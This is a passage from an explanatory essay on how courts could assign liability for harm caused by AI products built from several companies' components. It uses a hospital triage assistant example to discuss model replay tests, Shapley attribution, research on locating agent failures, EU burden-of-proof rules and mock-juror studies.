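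The developer may still choose not to test, because it would then have to pay only when victims can show that it should have tested. If they would succeed in 40% of cases, its expected cost is 40% of $200,000, or $80,000, which is $30,000 less than if it tested. Testing would be cheaper only if victims succeeded more than 55% of the time. Testing and then leaving the fault in place would be worse for the developer than either option, since its own records would prove that it knew about the fault.

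Strict liability removes part of this problem. If the developer must pay for harm caused by the fault whether or not it knew about the fault, it expects to lose $200,000 by doing nothing and $110,000 by testing and repairing, so it tests. But a claimant still has to prove that the model was defective, and the developer's test results may be the best evidence. Under either rule, the developer has a reason to keep few records of faults that it can't or won't repair, and to publish even fewer.

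This matters more for foundation models than for most products because outsiders know so little about them. Ramakrishnan points out that society relies heavily on the developers to discover and understand the risks. He concludes that liability alone is inadequate and in some respects perverse. He proposes regulation that applies before any harm occurs, with government bodies or credibly neutral experts making sure that developers properly investigate and reduce the risks.

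A duty to test would stop the developer from saving money by not looking for problems. It would also require a minimum of effort from the developer, who could not leave everything to the integrator. But the duty would work only as well as the tests. A government body might struggle to keep up with new models, and outside experts might hesitate to criticise a developer that paid them. Even competent inspectors would concentrate on the most serious dangers, and they might miss a model's tendency to overlook blood clots in certain patients.

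Lawmakers could also limit the use of test results in court, as American federal courts already do with repairs. If a company fixes a staircase after someone falls, the injured person generally can't use the repair to prove negligence, because otherwise companies might hesitate to make repairs. A comparable rule for safety tests would encourage developers to investigate and publish, but it would also take important evidence away from injured people.

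A narrower rule would protect a developer only if it found a fault, promptly told its customers and began to correct it. A developer that hid a fault would get no protection. In Variant A, the software firm would learn about the missed clots in time to write its own safety rule.

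## How can anyone prove which company's choice caused the harm?

Every rule described so far depends on a court being able to find out why the triage assistant gave the man with the clot a low score, which the companies themselves may not know. Until the court knows whether the problem came from the model, the software firm's work or the nurse, it cannot decide whether a component was defective or divide a loss by fault.

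### What the patient has to show

The man can prove his injury with hospital records. He also has to show that a defect or somebody's carelessness produced the low score, that a particular company was responsible, and that the nurse would have kept him at the hospital if the score had been right.

One bad score proves little about a defect, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. A model that underrates a patient's symptoms in one run out of 50 and a model that does so in one out of three could both produce the same low score in a single run.

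Singling out one company is also hard because the score depended on the model's training, the software firm's instructions, any documents the software retrieved and what the nurse typed. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* treats an AI system's output as the result of layers of human choices, from the goal set in training to the oversight after release, and proposes that courts trace a harm back through them. It names four remaining gaps, including how to divide responsibility among many contributors and how to prove fault inside an opaque model.

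The evidence is spread across several organizations. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, note that each company in a supply chain can usually see only the parts it manages, so typically nobody can see them all. In the triage example, the developer's servers may hold the request and the answer, the software firm has its own instructions and document collection, and only the hospital knows what the nurse saw and did. By the time the man sues, the developer may have replaced the model and the firm may have rewritten its instructions.

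Negligence also requires proof that the harm would not have happened without the company's carelessness. Ramakrishnan discusses a developer that skipped safety tests. An injured person would have to prove that the tests would have revealed the fault and that the developer would then have fixed the model or held it back.

### Running the original model again

Hacker and Holweg, who would divide liability by causation, propose a way to find the source of a fault without looking inside the model. Someone would run the original, unmodified model on the same inputs and compare the results. If the original also produced the harmful output in a statistically significant number of cases, its developer would be liable. Otherwise, only the company that modified the model would be liable.

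In Variant D, where the software firm's retraining removed the model's caution, an expert would enter the man's details exactly as the nurse did, 100 times with the assistant as it was that night and 100 times with the original model put back. The instructions, documents and settings would stay the same, so only the retraining would differ.

Suppose the original model misses the warning sign in 2 of its 100 runs and the retrained one in 30. At most 2 of those 30 failures would have happened anyway, so the retraining accounts for at least 28 of them:

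(30 − 2) / 30 ≈ 93%

The true share could be higher, because retraining may have cured some of the original model's mistakes while adding new ones.

With only 100 runs of each version, chance could have distorted both figures. The original model's true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 7%, and the retrained model's as low as 21%. Even at those rates, retraining would account for about two thirds of the failures, which meets the usual civil standard of "more likely than not". If the original had failed 20 times instead of 2, only a third of the failures could be confidently attributed to retraining. The man could not then prove that retraining caused his harm, but he would have a much better claim against the developer, because its original model would miss a clot one time in five.

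Statistical significance is a poor dividing line for this purpose. It measures how sure the expert can be that a failure rate is not a fluke, not how large the rate is. If the expert ran the original model 10,000 times and it missed the sign 200 times, it would clearly fail sometimes. Hacker and Holweg's wording might then make the developer liable, although its model accounts for at most one fifteenth of the assistant's failures. Courts would do better to look at the size of the difference.

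The same method works for instructions. In Variant B, the expert would delete the line about keeping referrals down and rerun the case. In Variant A, the failures would continue no matter what she changed outside the model.

### When two changes interact

Testing one change at a time can mislead if two changes make each other worse. Suppose one company retrained the model, another wrote the instructions, and the expert tested every combination on the man's details.

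| Failures in 100 runs | Neutral instructions | Instructions to limit referrals |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2 | 10 |
| Retrained model | 12 | 30 |

The instructions alone add 8 failures and the retraining alone adds 10, but together they add 28. Each company could truthfully say that most of the harm would not have happened if the other had done nothing.

One solution is the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages each contributor's effect over every possible order of contributions. If the instructions come first, they add 8 failures and the retraining then adds 20. If the retraining comes first, it adds 10 and the instructions then add 18. Averaging the two orders assigns 15 of the 28 extra failures to the retraining and 13 to the instructions. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), which describes a tool for tracing AI agents' failures, uses this method where several steps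 interact. The tool has passed tests only on artificial cases with known answers.

A court should not base its judgment on the result alone, because the calculation would give the same result for a reckless instruction as for a reasonable one that added the same number of failures.

### What the comparison leaves open

The comparison in Variant D shows that retraining caused the failures, but not whether the developer should have foreseen them and warned its customers. If it should have, its silence may have contributed to the same 28 failures. The man needs the developer's internal test results and correspondence to settle that.

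A carefully retrained model may also be a better comparison than the original. In a negligence claim, the software firm is responsible for the harm its carelessness added, and a careful firm might have retrained the model too. If careful retraining would have produced 5 failures in 100, the firm's carelessness accounts for 25 of the 30, or 83%.

A replay also doesn't show what the nurse would have done with a better score. That evidence has to come from her or from how the department usually treated patients with higher scores.

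A replay can also look reliable and still be wrong, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) showed in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*. In a test environment for AI agents where tools sometimes failed at random, they saved the state at 24 points and restored each saved state five times. The five copies always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved files had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided when a tool would fail. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved that too, every copy matched the original run.

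The experiment involved no language model, and the differences never changed the task's final result. It still shows that an expert who gets the same answer five times may not have reproduced what happened. Pakhomov and Nijkamp add that exact repetition may be impossible when a developer hosts the model, as it was on the one service they tried.

The man does not need an exact repetition, because the court wants to know how often each version fails, and the expert can estimate that from many runs. The restored assistant only has to behave, on average, like the one the nurse used. The expert could check this by replaying other patients' cases from the same week, without changing anything, and comparing the scores with those in the hospital's logs.

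The expert also needs the original model. Hacker and Holweg suggest a voluntary repository where developers would submit reference copies. If a developer had not registered a copy, courts would presume that its model was defective, or that the developer was at fault, until the developer proved that the original did not produce the harmful output. Developers with secrets to protect could instead show their evidence to a neutral third party under a confidentiality agreement. The presumption would need new legislation.

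The files range from gigabytes to terabytes, so storing them is practical. But a collection of the world's most valuable models would attract thieves, so the neutral third party may be the better option for leading developers. A hosted service may also include filters and hidden instructions that a copy of the model would lack.

### Tracing a fault through many steps

Some AI products have far more parts than the triage assistant. In a system of several AI agents, one may plan a task, others may search for information or write code, and another may check the work. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that such a system can fail without an error message, and that the effects of an early bad decision may appear only many steps later.

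*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI can find the faulty step by reading the records. The researchers collected failures from 127 multi-agent systems and labelled the agent and the step responsible for each. The best automated method named the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step only 14.2%.

Those records contained what each agent produced but not what it had received. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assembled complete records of 220 failures. Its main method identified the responsible component in 65.9% of cases and the decisive step in 30.3%. Without the inputs and the description of the system, accuracy fell to about 54% for the component and 17% for the step. Being able to rerun the system raised accuracy on the step to 33.3%.

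The drop gives a rough idea of what an injured person loses if one company withholds its records, since the hidden inputs included the instructions given to each component. Newer AI models would probably score higher than the ones tested, but some of the difficulty would remain because the question itself is hard. Even the human experts who labelled these failures did not fully agree. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their agreement was 0.72 on the component and 0.64 on the step.

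The labels also depend on a rule that a court might not follow. Chen and colleagues attribute a failure to a later component if it was supposed to catch an earlier mistake and missed it. In the hospital case, this rule would often make the nurse's error the decisive one, even in Variant A, because she was supposed to check the score. Tort law can hold responsible both the party that made a mistake and the party that failed to catch it.

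*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tests diagnoses of failed tasks without using labels. It cites research showing that always blaming the last step would have been right 67–96% of the time on older tests, so high scores on those tests may mean little. In its own test, an AI model reads the record of a failed task in a simulated back office and chooses one action to replace. The software restores the office to the moment before that action, makes the change and lets the original agent finish the task five times. The score is the improvement over five attempts that keep the agent's own action, so the diagnosis gets no credit for luck.

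On 62 failures, the best of 13 leading models raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points, although the differences between models were too small to rank them reliably. There were 5 failures that no model repaired. This is much stronger evidence than a reading of the transcript, but Canale and Soulis could restore every situation perfectly, and no hospital can do that. They also acknowledge that an action that repairs a failure need not be its original cause. A second nurse checking every low score might have saved the man in all of the first four variants, but her absence did not cause the model's blind spot.

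Canale and Soulis also asked five models to supervise tasks live and step in before a mistake became irreversible. GPT-6.1 Sol, among the best at diagnosing failures afterwards, was the weakest live supervisor. Courts should also be careful with hindsight. An expert who knows that a patient was hurt may be able to find the fault in a day, but that does not show that a reasonable company would have noticed it beforehand.

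### How faults build up along the chain

Mistakes can also spread from one part of a system to the next. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite a test called ChainSWE, in which AI agents repaired a series of bugs in the same program. The agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when the researchers restored the code to a correct state before each repair, but 36.5% when each repair started from the code that earlier repairs had left. The inherited code accounted for 48% of the later failures.

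Sometimes an AI system causes harm even though no part of it is clearly faulty. Neumann and Singh imagine a mental health chatbot for a company's staff. An employee writes that he feels overwhelmed, and a database adds his recent messages about deadlines and late nights. A service from another supplier classifies this as a crisis, and a language model writes a reply based on a crisis plan. The employee's passing complaint becomes a formal report. Each component did roughly what its maker intended, so testing any one of them might reveal nothing wrong.

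In such a case, the comparison should include the connections between components. An expert could leave out the late-night messages, or raise the classifier's threshold for reporting a crisis, and see which changes prevent the formal report. If only the combination produces the report, it makes sense to look first at the company that chose the combination, because nobody else could have tested it as a whole.

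### Legal help with missing evidence

The EU's new product liability directive has several rules for claimants who lack evidence. If the man presents enough evidence to make his claim plausible, a court can order the company he is suing to disclose relevant evidence it holds, while protecting trade secrets. If the company does not comply, the court presumes the product was defective.

The court also presumes a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary or reasonably foreseeable use. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) notes that this requires some idea of what the product should never do. Labelling a patient without a pulse "not urgent" would be an obvious malfunction in a triage assistant, but underrating the urgency of a difficult case once in 50 runs probably would not.

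Another presumption applies when technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure. The claimant must then show only that the product is likely defective or that the defect likely caused the injury. Courts also presume causation if a product is defective and such defects typically cause that kind of injury. The company may rebut any of these presumptions.

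The man would not have to explain the model's inner workings. According to the European Law Institute, the directive's definition of a defect lets a court judge software by how it behaves, without examining the code. A result like 30 failures in 100 runs would therefore be useful evidence by itself.

These rules help him most against the software firm. Evidence that the assistant failed may not be enough against the developer, because the defect has to be in the model. According to the European Law Institute, if two flaws are proven and either could have caused the injury, but nobody can tell which did, national law governs, and countries differ significantly on this. National law also decides many questions about harm that came through a human decision, such as the nurse's.

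Claimants get less help with proof when the directive doesn't cover the harm. In 2025 the Commission withdrew its proposed AI liability directive, which would have made fault-based claims easier to prove. Hacker and Holweg write that, without it, the burden of proof in complex supply chains will be onerous for individuals and sometimes impossible to meet.

EU discrimination law is an exception because it does not require fault. Hacker and Holweg would use the replay test in these cases to decide both who owes the victim and who finally pays. Suppose a chatbot built on a modified model wrongly refuses certain groups car insurance. If the original model discriminates in the same way, its developer would be jointly liable with the other companies, which could recover from it everything they had paid. If only the modified version discriminates, the developer would owe nothing. This rule is simple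 to apply but too generous to an insurer that never tested the chatbot on its own customers.

### Inferring carelessness from a malfunction

Ramakrishnan proposes a "malfunction doctrine" for American negligence law. If a model behaves in a clearly unacceptable way, for example by encouraging a user to commit suicide, the injured person could take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. The jury could infer carelessness from the behaviour but would not have to. A stronger version would make the developer prove that it had taken reasonable care.

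The idea extends an old rule called *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself", which lets a jury infer negligence from an accident that ordinarily happens only when somebody has been careless. Ramakrishnan suggests two tests for a malfunction: whether the behaviour would have been a serious crime or a deliberate wrong if a person had done it, and whether it broke a clear expectation of safety.

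His best argument concerns expert witnesses. Most people who understand leading models well work for the developers, used to work for them, or depend on them for access to the models. An injured person may have all the relevant documents and still find no qualified expert willing to explain them to a jury.

The doctrine would be less useful to the man with the clot. It makes carelessness easier to prove, but not causation, and it does not identify the careless company. The developer of a consumer chatbot usually made both the model and the product, but with the triage assistant, a jury could as easily infer that the software firm was careless as that the developer was. The man would need something like the replay test before he could use the inference against the developer.

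### Should each company have to prove its own share?

Courts already relax the rules for proving causation when requiring strict proof would defeat a whole class of deserving claims. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court reasoned that if an act is careless because it raises the risk of a particular accident, and that accident happens, a jury may conclude that the carelessness caused it. Ramakrishnan expects judges to be similarly flexible with AI developers when the evidence of carelessness is strong.

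Some courts go further and make the defendant prove that it did not cause the harm. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and son drowned in a motel pool that had neither a lifeguard nor the required warning sign, and nobody saw what happened. The California Supreme Court made the motel prove that the lack of a lifeguard had not caused the deaths, partly because a lifeguard would have been a witness. The same reasoning fits a company that kept no logs, since that failure is why the evidence is missing.

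American law also has a rule for cases where several careless parties together cause one injury. Under section 433B of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a party that wants to pay for only part of the harm has to prove that the harm can be divided. In an AI case, the companies could then have to run the replay test themselves. The developer would run the original model to show that 93% of the failures came from retraining, and the software firm would look for evidence against that. The patient could collect his money without having to prove which company was right.

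Making the companies prove their shares of the harm is fairer than asking a patient to trace its cause, because the companies have the models, the logs and the engineers. But some companies can do this more easily than others. A large developer can rerun its own model cheaply, while a small software firm may have no access to an old version and no budget for thousands of tests. Without a right to use the version it built on, the firm could end up paying for a fault it cannot show was the developer's. Shifting the burden also makes sense only after the claimant has shown that each company did something wrong. Otherwise, every supplier would have to prove its innocence whenever a product failed.

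### How jurors handle blame for the machine

Even with good evidence, a jury still has to assign each party a percentage of fault, and people sometimes blame the AI itself, which cannot be sued. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens to that blame. The study recruited 199 Americans online as mock jurors and gave each two of four short cases, such as a scam using a cloned voice or an AI agent that deleted a business's data. The jurors divided fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person using it and the AI system. After learning that the AI could not legally bear fault, they divided the fault again among the other three.

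In the first round, 36% of the participants whose answers passed the study's checks blamed the AI in at least one case, giving 97 allocations with some fault for the AI. In 73% of these allocations, some of the AI's share went to the victim, the user or both, rather than all of it going to the company.

That figure exaggerates the problem, because the other parties' shares have to grow somewhat when one party disappears. Nguyen and colleagues therefore also measured how often the victim's or user's share grew more than proportionally, which happened in 27% of the allocations.

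A few victims would receive much less money as a result. One participant first assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. When the AI could no longer be assigned fault, the victim's share rose to 25% and the company's fell to 30%. If damages are reduced in proportion to the victim's fault, a victim with a $100,000 loss would receive $75,000 instead of $90,000.

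The participants read brief summaries, heard no lawyers and did not deliberate together, so real juries might behave differently. The study also treated the AI's deployer and the developer of the underlying model as one party, so the results do not show whether jurors would blame the developer or the deployer, whose name users see. Nguyen and colleagues reason that the companies can divide liability by contract, but that is less convincing when the deployer is a small firm on standard terms or has gone bankrupt.

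In the triage case, the man did nothing wrong, so the share of blame a jury first gave the machine would be more likely to end up with the nurse. An expert's comparison could help by giving the jury something more specific to blame than "the AI", such as a particular company's retraining decision. Nguyen and colleagues suggest joint and several liability for those who deploy or use generative AI carelessly, so that victims lose less money when blame is misplaced.

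### Would easier proof produce better records?

Developers already have a reason not to look for faults they might have to admit to. Rules that make it easier to prove a case could strengthen or weaken that reason, depending on which side loses when evidence is missing.

Suppose a developer faces a €1 million claim. With full records, a court would find its model at fault 30% of the time, so the developer expects to pay €300,000. If it keeps no records and the claimant has to prove everything, the claimant might win only 10% of the time. The developer then expects to pay €100,000, so it is better off without records. But if a court presumes fault when records are missing, the claimant might win 80% of the time, and the developer would expect to pay €800,000. Keeping records would then save it €500,000, less the cost of storage.

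Hacker and Holweg advise companies to keep audit trails because the EU directive's presumptions can shift the burden of proof to them. However, the presumption for refusing disclosure applies only to evidence that a company has, so it doesn't cover a company that never recorded anything. The separate presumption for excessively difficult cases may help the claimant, but only if he can show that a defect was likely.

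The need to prove causation can affect how developers release their models. Ramakrishnan points out that when a criminal uses a downloadable model in a cyberattack, victims may be unable to show which model it was, whereas a hosted service can log its use. A developer that wanted to avoid lawsuits might therefore release a downloadable model, even though that is riskier. Under a negligence rule, that choice could itself count as careless, so developers would have less reason to make it.

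The malfunction doctrine could leave the public with less information. Claimants who must prove carelessness search a company's files and publicise what they find, which some scholars value as a way to expose dangerous products. Claimants who can rely on the malfunction alone have less need to search. Ramakrishnan accepts this drawback because he thinks it is wrong to make an injured person pay for an investigation that mainly benefits others. He also notes that people suing OpenAI have made detailed allegations about its safety testing anyway, since evidence of serious wrongdoing can increase damages.

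The effect of these presumptions probably differs by type of record. A copy of the original model can clear its developer, so a presumption against developers who lack one would encourage them to keep a copy. An engineer's memo warning that the model misses blood clots can only hurt the developer in a lawsuit, unless the developer acted on it, so presumptions about missing logs would do little to encourage people to write such memos.

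A law or contract could therefore require a minimum record rather than rely on incentives. For each triage score, the record would include the exact model version, the full instructions, any retrieved documents, the settings, the symptoms entered, the score and what the nurse did next. The hospital could keep the patient's details, which it must protect anyway, and the developer could keep only a working copy of each model version for as long as patients could still sue. An expert could then rerun the man's case without relying on any company to remember what it had changed.
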